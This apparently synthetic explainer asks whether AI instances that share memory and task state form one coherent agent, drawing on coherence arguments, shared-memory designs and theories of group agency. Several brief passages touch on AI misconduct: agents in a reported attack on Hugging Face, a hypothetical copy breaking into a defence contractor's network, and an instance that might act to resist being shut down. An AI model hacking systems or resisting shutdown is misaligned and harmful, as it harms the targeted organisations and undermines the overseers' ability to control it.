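# Whether AI instances that share memory and task state form one coherent agent

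## What instances, systems and coherence are

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and one trained network can run many times at once. AI companies increasingly give a job to a group of runs that divide the work and read each other's notes, rather than to a single run. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into teams. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on a famous mathematical problem. The newsletter Understanding AI, which describes both episodes, calls the agents in the July attack "mostly clones".

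Descriptions of AI instances that share memory and task state can easily switch between "the agents" and "the swarm". The choice matters for a well-known argument that agents come under pressure to be coherent, meaning roughly that their beliefs and preferences must fit together. If the group is the agent, the pressure may apply to the group and not to its members individually.

### One coding task, four instances

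Suppose a developer asks a coding system to add a second currency to an online shop. The *model* is the trained network, a fixed set of numerical weights. An *instance* is one run of that model with its own *context window*, which is the text it can use to produce its next output, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. The instance that receives the request is the *orchestrator*. It reads the project, splits the job into three parts and starts three more instances, called *subagents*. One changes the database, one changes the checkout page and one writes tests. Each subagent works from the orchestrator's instructions and whatever it reads for itself, then sends its result back to the orchestrator, which combines all three.

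That makes four instances, and one model if they all run on the same weights. *Model Medicine* (2026) compares the arrangement to cells that share a genome but develop differently. In the case it describes, the main agent keeps permanent files and builds up experience, while its subagent has a context window made for one task and keeps nothing after the session.

An instance is hard to identify by its hardware, because several machines may process a single conversation and one chip may serve many conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), following the philosopher David Chalmers, therefore distinguishes the physical instance from the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. The four instances in the shop example are virtual. Even a virtual instance can have unclear boundaries, since some products switch models in the middle of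 a conversation.

Instances don't automatically share what is in their context windows. *Context Lake* (2026) describes what an instance holds in its context as "invisible to other concurrent agents". To exchange information, the instances need *shared memory*, which is any store that several of them can read and write, such as a folder of files, a message board or a database. The most useful thing to keep there is the *task state*, the record of what the instances have decided, done, claimed and left open. In the shop, that might include a note on how to round converted prices. The formal definition of an agent in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) allows for this, since the history on which an agent acts may include the state of a shared workspace and other agents' contributions. A *multi-instance system* consists of the instances, their shared memory, the task state and the software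 that runs them.

How much instances share varies a lot. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Its subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not steer them once they had started. When an early version gave subagents an instruction as vague as "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic also thought at the time that the design suited most coding jobs badly, because they have fewer truly parallel parts than research does, but that judgement is now dated. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other,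 according to interviews with its researcher Noam Brown summarised by Understanding AI.

### Coherence of belief and of preference

Coherent beliefs follow the rules of probability. No probability is below zero, a certainty has probability 1, and if two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Someone who gives a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation slightly violates the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how this could lose them money. At those odds, they should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. The pair costs $1.02 and pays exactly $1. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the person taking it, that together guarantee a loss.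 A theorem shows that any betting odds that break the rules of probability allow a Dutch book. A converse theorem shows that odds that obey the rules do not, given some restrictions on the bets.

Preferences are coherent when they fit together well enough for expected utility to rank them. In the version that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses, this means that some function $u$ gives every final outcome $o$ a number such that, for any two options $X$ and $Y$,

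$$X \text{ is at least as preferred as } Y \iff \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \ \ge\ \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under option $X$. The value of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

Gustafsson's example of a violation is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers less sugar in both cases for health reasons. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, and no numbers assigned to the three options can match that ranking. A trader who offers the right swaps can lead the drinker back to the original cup with less money than before, which is called a *money pump*.

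Coherence is weak evidence that an agent is right. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) mentions a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, a forecast that is absurd but perfectly coherent.

### The claim that incoherence is costly

The standard claim is that incoherent agents end up worse off by their own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues for this with AI in mind. In one example, a person with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays a penny to swap one slice for another, accepts two free swaps, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. By their own standards, they would have done better to keep the slice and the penny. The essay presents this as one case of a large family of results, which imply that if an agent never defeats itself in such ways, an observer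 can describe it as having probabilities and a utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes and disputes a blunter version of the claim, that any system either acts like a maximiser of expected utility or throws away resources.

If incoherence wastes resources, then anything that penalises waste also penalises incoherence, whether it is the agent's own reflection, a developer who trains on results or a competitor. Any such process is a *coherence pressure*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* calls much the same thing "coherence forces".

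Each step has its critics. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the best-known theorem about expected utility derives a utility function from axioms and does not mention exploitation. Showing that violating the axioms leads to losses requires separate money-pump arguments, which have their own assumptions. Gustafsson defends such arguments but concedes that the textbook money pump fails against someone who looks ahead, so he redesigns the sequence of offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an incoherent person may never meet a clever bookmaker or may refuse to bet. AI Impacts notes that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Yudkowsky's essay acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.

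These objections narrow the claim without refuting it. Incoherence makes an agent vulnerable to losses, but it puts pressure on the agent to become coherent only where something actually exploits that vulnerability.

### Contradictions that no instance meets

Language models give incoherent answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen of them for the probability that a stock's return would fall in a given range, and put each question in a separate session, as happens when the questions come from different users. In one especially bad case, the answers were 0.40 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for either. The last should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. Someone betting against all three numbers could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely,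 and about 20 cents for the worst of the fifteen. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the figure tenfold.

Preferences show something similar. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements about possible outcomes and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each, seven steps in all. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model that values the feature being varied should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. Across three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this held across all seven steps in only 25 to 54% of cases without reasoning and 58 to 74% with it. The largest model was not the most consistent. The test is strict, since one small dip in how often a model chooses a stronger version counts as a failure, but the failures are far too common to dismiss.

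Whose contradictions are these, though? No session in the stock experiment contained all three numbers. The instance that answered 0.40 gave one probability, and one probability between 0 and 1 cannot contradict itself. Such an instance is *context-bound*: its beliefs and aims in a task depend on what its own context contains. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing a model's coherence within one fixed role at a time, on the ground that it is unclear whether probabilities given in different roles ought to agree at all. A context-bound instance therefore seems to escape the pressure. It has nothing in view to correct, and the loss, if anyone ever inflicts it, falls somewhere else. (Training acts on the weights that all the instances share, so the model may not get off so lightly.)

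In the shop example, the database subagent has found no code that reads an old price column, and gives a probability of 0.7 that deleting the column is safe. The checkout subagent has opened a reporting script that does read the column, and gives a probability of 0.7 that deleting it is unsafe. Each figure is reasonable given what that subagent has read. If the two worked on separate projects for separate owners, their disagreement would not need fixing.

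But the two instances share a code base, a budget and a goal. If one deletes the column and the other writes code that needs it, the tests fail and the repair comes out of the shared budget. This is like one bettor paying 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if deletion is safe, and another 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is not. The bettor loses 40 cents either way. The system therefore contains a contradiction that neither instance could see.

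An instance can encounter a contradiction without resolving it. Shared notes help only if some instance reads them, and adding more text to the context window can reduce coherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name and a current news headline to their prompts, the forecasts became markedly less coherent.

### Three separate questions

People who say that a swarm "wants" something or "contradicts itself" often conflate three questions: whether the system is one agent, whether it is coherent, and whether anything pushes it to become coherent.

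In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib tell a story in which an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The copies bring in other companies' models, and one of them breaks into a defence contractor's network. The story raises the question of whether the seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen. The paper defines an agent as any entity, or collection of entities, that acts to bring about "a set of relatively coherent goals". A collective that acts on its own beliefs and aims is a *group agent*.

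Whether instances form one agent or several affects how they would respond to shutdown and punishment. If every instance of a model shares the same goals, ending one conversation is not a shutdown from the agent's point of view, because many other instances keep running. But if each conversation has its own goals, ending it may be something the agent would act to prevent. Similarly, punishing one of two instances does not deter them if they share a goal and do not care which of them achieves it.

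The word "relatively" in that definition allows a single agent to be incoherent in the strict sense, as the coffee drinker is. A system can be too. Suppose the shop's four instances have one goal, one budget and one record of decisions that all of them follow, and that this is enough to make them one agent. The orchestrator needs a currency library and starts a fresh subagent for each comparison. One prefers library A to B because it is faster. Another prefers B to C for its licence. A third prefers C to A because it is smaller. The system's preferences now form a cycle, like the coffee drinker's, and it could keep swapping libraries until the budget runs out.

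Two instances can also produce coherent output together and still be two agents. Suppose one instance of a model works for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, and both have read the same survey. Their probabilities that the roof needs replacing, or that prices will rise, agree with each other and obey the rules of probability, and the contract they draft together contains no contradiction. Yet one is trying to bring the price down and the other to push it up. Arbel and colleagues warn that instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the related point that an observer may be able to rationalise behaviour as coherent when it is not, because coherence depends on internal features as well as outward behaviour.

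Coherence is also separate from pressure to become coherent. A system may be coherent without any such pressure because its designer let one instance make every choice. Another may lose money every day through its contradictions and never change, because nobody traces the loss to its cause. Training, competition and outsiders who exploit a system's contradictions could all supply pressure, but only if the loss affects something that can change in response. In the shop, the orchestrator receives the failed test results and can write a rule about the price column into the shared notes. If someone deletes the notes, the next four instances may well make the same mistake.

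## How instances share memory and task state

A rule in the shop's shared notes helps only if one instance writes it, the software keeps it and a later instance reads it. Multi-instance systems differ in how they handle these steps, and the differences affect which contradictions an instance can notice. Three designs are common, and developers often mix them.

### An orchestrator and its subagents

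In the shop's own design, instances exchange little text. Each subagent receives an instruction at the start and returns a result at the end, which only the orchestrator reads. The subagent then stops, and whatever it read or tried is lost unless it wrote that into the result or a file.

Some of this loss is deliberate. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that needs a few facts about an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. A subagent reads the full order history, which takes up more than 2,000 tokens, and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, such as the order's status and date. This leaves room in the support agent's context for the diagnosis. But if the fault depends on something the subagent left out, such as an earlier replacement, the support agent may have no sign that anything is missing.

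Subagents also cannot read each other's findings. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which a security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that should change an architecture subagent's analysis. The architecture subagent learns of the flaw only if the orchestrator sees the connection and passes the finding on, and important details are often lost after several such handoffs. For its research system, Anthropic suggests that subagents save their full output to files and give the orchestrator a short reference. This preserves the text, but the orchestrator still has to open the file to read it.

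### Peers with a common task list

A system can also work without an orchestrator. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen instances of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Each instance had its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it wrote a text file to a shared folder. If two instances claimed the same task, the version-control software git forced the second to choose another. After finishing a task, an instance fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. A new session then started with an empty context.

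The instances wrote claims, code, progress notes and lists of failed approaches that any peer could read. But each instance worked on a copy that might be out of date until it fetched the others' changes. The reasoning behind a piece of code was lost at the end of the session unless the instance had written it down.

Over nearly 2,000 sessions, and for about $20,000, the team produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The method worked well while there were many separate failing tests. The kernel was harder because it was one large task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that different instances hit bugs in different files.

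### A blackboard

In a blackboard system, the contents of a shared store determine which agent works next. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) describes a main agent that posts requests for data. Helper agents are each responsible for a different group of files and respond if they have something useful. In one case, three of the eight helpers answered, each with file locations, code for loading the data and advice on preparing it. The main agent did not have to know in advance which helper held which files. When no helper can respond usefully, the main agent rewords the request and posts it again.

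*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) goes further by removing the agents' separate memories, so they communicate only through the board. A control unit, also a language model, reads the question and the current messages and picks which agent acts next. One agent's job is to find contradictions among the messages and name the agents involved.

Instances that use a blackboard share only what they post, and a post has no effect if the control unit never selects the instance that could use it. Without a control unit, instances can keep responding to each other's posts, using up tokens without making progress. Anthropic recommends an explicit stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings.

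Such stores can support very large projects. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes Prove2Me, a platform that Claude used to produce the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The platform holds a tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. The proof took 11 days and needed 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools and a shared database. Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well because proof-checking software can verify each entry, which lets an instance build on a theorem without knowing how it was proved.

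### From the store to the context

All these designs share text, but sharing text is not the same as sharing a belief. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, treats an agent's context as the union of what it retrieves from private memory and what it retrieves from shared memory. For instance $i$ at time $t$, this is

$$C_i(t) = R_i(P_i,t)\ \cup\ R_i(S,t),$$

where $P_i$ is the instance's private memory, $S$ is the shared store, and $R_i$ picks out what the instance has retrieved from each by time $t$. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) gives the next step, from context to action. Adapted to several instances, its formula becomes

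$$a_i(t) \sim \pi_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid I_i,\ o_i(t),\ C_i(t)\big).$$

Instance $i$ samples its action $a_i(t)$ from a probability distribution that depends on the model's weights $\theta$ and on the instance's instructions $I_i$, latest observation $o_i(t)$ and context.

The store $S$ affects the action only through the part that the instance has retrieved, so it does not appear in the second formula. Suppose the shop's database subagent reads the shared notes at 9:58, and at 10:00 the checkout subagent adds a warning that a reporting script still uses the old price column. The warning is not in the database subagent's context, so that subagent still judges the deletion safe and goes ahead. The two subagents disagree even though they have the same weights and access to the same store.

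Where the checkout subagent puts the warning also affects which instances see it. *Memorix* (2026) distinguishes several ways that text enters a coding agent's context. The software inserts some rule files in full before the agent starts. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder. With packaged instructions called skills, the agent sees only a name and description until it asks for the full text. Ordinary files enter the context only when the agent reads them. A warning in the main rule file will therefore reach every instance that starts afterwards, while the same warning in a file beside the reporting script may reach none.

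Instances that retrieve the same entry can still form different beliefs. When the benchmark *PiSAs* (2026) gives agents shared memory, it appends the contents of the store to every agent's context, but each agent reads them alongside its own documents and messages. An entry such as "The script still uses this column" might lead one instance to keep the column and another to rewrite the script and then delete the column.

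Cursor, which makes a code editor, has tried to give all its instances the same starting information. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a "Field Guide", a folder that the instances write and whose index the software inserts into each instance's context at the start. This comes close to *common information*, meaning what every instance knows and knows the others know. But it includes only what fits within a line limit, and each instance gets the index as it was when that instance started.

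### Stale reads and colliding writes

A stale read happens when an instance acts on a value that has since changed. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that language models are prone to this because software adds new text to the end of the context and leaves the earlier text unchanged. An instance that has read a value therefore goes on treating it as current after another instance changes it, unless the software makes the first instance read the value again or sends it a message about the change.

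*Context Lake* gives an example from a warehouse whose records show two units in stock. One agent finds that a unit is defective, and ten milliseconds later the recorded inventory drops to one. Forty milliseconds after that, a shipping agent with an order for two units reads the new figure and asks for approval to split the shipment. If it had read the inventory 50 milliseconds earlier, it would have promised a unit that the warehouse could not ship.

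Instances that write to the same file can erase each other's work because a language model takes time to work out what to write. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models each operation as a generation phase, in which the agent plans its changes, followed by a write phase that makes them all at once. Suppose two instances in the shop both find the rule for rounding prices marked "undecided". One spends three minutes on code that rounds each item, and the other spends three minutes on code that rounds the total. Both choices are sensible given what the instances read, but both instances then write to the same file, and the later write erases the earlier one.

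A bad entry can also do more damage in an agent's memory than in an ordinary database because, as *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out, it influences behaviour. An outdated guideline causes new failures, and a contradicted rule can make an agent switch back and forth. When instances share the memory, a bad entry can affect every instance that retrieves it.

### A bird that does not match its background

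Some conflicts arise even when no instance has misread or overwritten anything. The best-known example comes from Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that can move up and down. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that does not look like part of a game and moves incorrectly. The orchestrator then has to combine the two.

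Giving both subagents the original request and the full history of how the orchestrator divided it enlarges the shared part of their contexts in the formula above, and should prevent the first misunderstanding. But Yan argues that the bird and the background could still come out in completely different visual styles. No one had specified a style, so each subagent chose one by drawing, which illustrates Yan's principle that "actions carry implicit decisions". Neither recorded its choice, so the other could not retrieve it from the shared store.

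Better retrieval cannot solve this problem. Someone has to choose the style beforehand, the subagents have to write down such choices as they work, or one instance has to do both parts. In 2025, Yan preferred the last option, with a single instance working through the task in order. For very long tasks, a separate model would compress the history into its key events and decisions. He conceded that this compression is hard to get right. It also brings back the risk of losing information in summaries.

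A day after Yan's essay, Anthropic described a research system built on subagents. On an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

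Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic more or less agrees, since it presents separate context windows as a way to use more tokens on a problem than one agent can, but the 90.2% figure does not measure how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

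The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of task. Research subagents looking up the directors of different companies make few choices that can clash, since one company's directors don't depend on another's, whereas subagents writing parts of the same program constantly make choices that can clash.

### What the two firms have said since

Anthropic's later guidance is more specific about when to divide a task. Anthropic says there that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic now advises developers to divide work by the context it needs, so the instance that writes a feature should also write its tests, and work that would need frequent synchronisation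 should stay with one agent.

Cognition has moved the other way and now deploys multi-agent systems, within limits. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that they work best when one instance makes all the changes and the others contribute advice or criticism. One of Cognition's products reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it starts with none of the coder's context. It then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, which lets it question instructions that the coder accepted. Starting fresh also keeps its context short, and models tend to reason worse as their contexts grow. Sharing more context is therefore not always better, even when the aim is a consistent product.

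Cognition also lets one Devin manage several others. Yan says the managing agents wrongly assumed that they shared state with the agents they had started. By default, those agents also didn't pass messages back for the rest of the team, which he attributes to training that never required it. He considers free-form swarms of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

Cursor's experience is some evidence against that view. Lin describes swarms that rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with many agents changing the code at once. Using the model Grok 4.5, an old version of the swarm accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts within two hours, and Cursor paused it. A redesigned version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours and passed 80% of a test suite that the agents did not know existed. In the new version, planners made the design decisions themselves and recorded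 them in shared documents. Code that relied on a decision referred to the relevant document, and the compiler checked the reference. The redesign put many implicit decisions in writing, in line with Yan's argument.

These are a company's results for its own product, and SQLite may be an unusually favourable case. Yan had objected that earlier demonstrations, including Carlini's compiler, had simple, checkable success criteria, which most real software lacks. A detailed manual also settles many questions the agents might otherwise have disagreed about.

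### Strong and eventual consistency

Database engineers have long had to decide how quickly a change must reach every reader. Under strong consistency, every read returns the most recent write and all readers see writes in the same order, but readers or writers have to wait for each other. Under eventual consistency, readers and writers can continue without waiting, but they may be using old data. Copies of the data can differ at first, but they will agree once writing stops and the updates have spread.

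In the shop, a strongly consistent store would show the warning about the price column to any instance that read the notes after 10:00. An eventually consistent store might keep showing some instances the 9:58 version. Neither store would change the context of an instance that had read the notes at 9:58 and did not read them again.

*Token Coherence* (2026) tries to close this gap with a method from computer chips, where processors keep local copies of data and must not use a copy that another processor has made out of date. Engineers call this cache coherence, which is unrelated to coherent beliefs or preferences. When one agent changes a shared document, the software marks the other agents' copies as invalid, and each agent fetches the new version only when it next needs it. Text from the old version may still remain in an agent's context, along with conclusions the agent drew from it.

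In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* noted that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. Such a definition would have to cover when a write becomes visible and how a reader should reconcile conflicting entries. Three months later, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* proposed a formal model with several levels of consistency, but the model does not directly match any single system in use.

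### Locks, single writers, versions and votes

A lock lets one instance claim an item and makes the others wait or do something else. It prevents two instances from changing the item at once but causes delay, which can be long if the holder keeps the lock while it generates text. Lin found the coarse locks in standard programming tools unworkable for hundreds of agents, and Cursor wrote its own version-control system, which peaks at around 1,000 changes per second. Locks also protect only the items they cover, so Yan's two subagents could have locked separate files and still chosen clashing styles.

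With a single writer, one instance makes all the changes to shared memory and the others can only propose them. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes Memory-R1, a system in which only a memory manager may change the store. Changes then happen in one order, and the writer has a chance to notice contradictory proposals because they all pass through its context. But every change has to wait for the writer, which may know the other instances' work only from summaries.

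With versioning, instances don't have to wait in a queue. The store numbers each version of an entry, and an instance submits its change with the number of the version it read. If the entry has changed in the meantime, the software rejects the submission. Old versions remain available, but the rejected instance has to redo its work, which in the rounding example could mean repeating three minutes of generation. The version number also doesn't show whether the intervening change matters.

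Voting has several instances judge a disputed entry and keeps the majority's answer. It protects against one instance's mistake but multiplies the compute needed by the number of voters. It helps less if the voters all make the same mistake, a natural worry when they run on the same weights. Yan thinks this worry is easy to exaggerate, because instances with separate contexts do not share biases the way one person doing two jobs would.

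*LatticeMind* (2026) picks one of several methods according to the type of conflict. A rule-based checker handles mechanical conflicts, and a language model judges the rest. In its example, an authoritative policy overrides a stale note, while a rollout plan that clashes with an accepted time slot goes back for revision. This separates claims that are probably wrong from plans that are reasonable but cannot both go ahead.

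### The argument for decision coherence

*Context Lake* argues for a much stricter standard, which it calls decision coherence. Under this standard, agents that take irreversible actions affecting one another must evaluate their decisions against one coherent picture of reality at the moment they decide. In the paper's main example, an online shop's checkout agent approves a laptop sale because the payment details look normal. Meanwhile, another agent notices that the buyer went straight to the checkout page without browsing, which can be a sign of a stolen account. It records this in a separate system that the checkout agent cannot consult in time, so the laptop goes to a thief.

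The paper then argues that connecting existing databases cannot solve the problem. Suppose a decision draws on a payments database and a search index, and each makes new data visible on its own schedule. An update will appear in one before the other, and an agent that reads both in the interval sees a combination of facts that never held at any moment. An outside coordinator can prevent this only if both systems can accept an update, keep it hidden and release it on command. The paper concludes that a single system has to govern all the data on which such decisions depend, and it adds a time limit $\Delta$:

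$$t_{\text{decision}} - t_{\text{retrieval}} < \Delta$$

for every observation that an agent uses.

The reasoning is sound but narrower than it seems, because the impossibility result applies only to systems that the paper defines as unable to hold back an update. Xiaowei Jiang, who wrote the paper, works at a company that is building the kind of system he calls for, and he leaves testing a prototype to future work.

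The standard is also hard for language models to meet. If a decision has shared effects, no agent may base it on relevant information that only that agent has, yet each instance has its own context and fills it with things the others have not read. Yan described a similar ideal in 2025, in which every action would take account of everything else in the system, but acknowledged that limited context windows often make this impossible.

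Decision coherence also differs from coherence in the sense of probability and expected utility. It constrains the information agents use, but not their preferences. The three subagents that compared currency libraries for the shop could all have read the same current facts and still produced their cycle, because each judged the libraries by a different feature.

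## What would make the whole system one agent

The three subagents that compared currency libraries for the shop made choices that form a cycle. If they are separate agents, none of them has made a mistake, because separate agents can want different things. If they are parts of a single agent, that agent has circular preferences, which a trader could exploit. The fact that the subagents read the same notes does not settle which description is right.

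### Beliefs and aims that belong to a group

Philosophers first faced this problem with companies, courts and states. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a theory of such group agents in a joint book, and List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends it to AI. In his account, an agent must have representational states, which serve as its beliefs about the world, and motivational states, which serve as its desires or goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings, using its beliefs to pursue its goals. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions.

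The conditions do not mention a brain or a body, so a group can meet them. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic", so it requires nothing mysterious. He treats group agents as real because social science cannot do without them. If economists have to ascribe aims to a firm to explain what it does, they have a provisional reason to believe the firm has aims.

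Much collective activity falls short of this. When workers strike, or villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, List holds that the agents are still the individual people, even if they share certain intentions. A multi-instance system resembles the villagers if its instances only divide the work and avoid interfering with each other. To resemble the firm, the system needs a record of the current situation and its goals, and that record has to guide what the instances do.

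A group agent also exists in addition to its members. A company's employees are still agents when the company is one too, so the shop's four instances could in principle make up a fifth agent. The members may even strongly disagree about what the group should do. According to List, this does not count against the group's agency as long as an observer still needs to treat the group as an agent to explain its behaviour.

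The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for agency is whether an observer can predict something's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. He calls an agent of this kind, one that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way, an intentional system. List accepts successful prediction only as evidence of agency, because he thinks the three conditions must actually hold.

An observer can decide whether a system is one agent by comparing predictions made from the beliefs and aims of the whole with predictions made from those of its parts. In the case of the sixteen instances that wrote Carlini's compiler, the team is the better unit. Someone who knows that the team wants every test to pass, and that no instance has claimed a certain failing test, can predict that one will soon take it. Predicting which one would require knowing what was in all sixteen contexts.

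But when the instances reached the Linux kernel, they all fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. A single agent that wanted a working kernel, and knew it had already fixed the bug, would not have done that. The behaviour makes more sense if we treat the system as sixteen agents, each believing it had found a bug that still needed fixing. The same system can therefore pass Dennett's test during one stretch of work and fail it during the next.

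Goldstein and Lederman have applied a similar approach to language models. According to *Where is the Mind?*, they look for entities whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They conclude that a model as a whole does not qualify.

### A commitment to settle conflicts

Carol Rovane sets a more demanding standard in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998). She argues that a commitment to overall rational unity is what makes something an agent in the full sense, which she calls a person. A person in this sense tries to take everything it believes and values into account, resolve the conflicts and act on the resulting overall judgement. Such a person need not correspond to a single human body. Several humans with a sufficiently close joint project could form one person, and one human could house more than one.

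Rovane requires the commitment, which an agent can have without fully succeeding. This matters for the two shop subagents that disagreed about whether deleting the old price column was safe. If they are separate agents, they can leave the disagreement unresolved, but if they are parts of one agent, they have to treat it as their own mistake and look into it.

Context-bound instances cannot notice on their own that their estimates conflict, because neither can see the other's. The developer would have to build a commitment to resolving such conflicts into the system, perhaps by instructing every instance to resolve contradictions in the notes before acting on them. That may not amount to a commitment, since software that blocks a deletion whenever two entries conflict behaves more like a fuse than like someone weighing reasons. The case for calling it a commitment is stronger if an instance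 then reads both entries, works out which is right and corrects the other.

### A causal test

Prediction can mislead because some things serve a purpose by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

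Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two figures swap, and the mouse starts choosing left. The change in its behaviour shows that it was going right because of where that led.

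The method can also separate an agent's goals from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Once the experimenter has found the goals, the method assigns decisions to the same agent if they respond to the same goal for its own sake.

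An experimenter could tell the instances working on the shop that deleting the price column will now break the owner's tax reports. If the orchestrator changes the plan and the subagents adjust their parts to protect the reports, their decisions respond to one goal. If the checkout subagent carries on because its only goal was to pass its own tests, its decisions serve a different goal.

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, fail the test on their own because they stop adapting when training ends. Kenton and colleagues treat the policy and its training process together as the agent. A language model is harder to classify because its weights are also fixed, but an instance can read about the tax reports in its context and choose differently.

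The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the observer includes. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's goal is to minimise $(R-Y)^2$, where $R$ is the reward and $Y$ is its rating of the chosen action, while the actor's goal is to make $Y$ high. A model that includes the ratings therefore has two agents with different goals, but a coarser model that leaves them out has one agent trying to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions.

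They reject a third description, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is just machinery, because it implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward, when it plainly is. A developer who inspected the instances of a multi-instance system one at a time could make a similar mistake and miss an aim that shows only in their combined behaviour.

When a robot helps a human and has the same goal, but only the human knows what the human prefers, the rule for grouping decisions assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as wrong and suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might fix it. The condition roughly requires that no two decisions by the same agent each depend on the other's decision rule.

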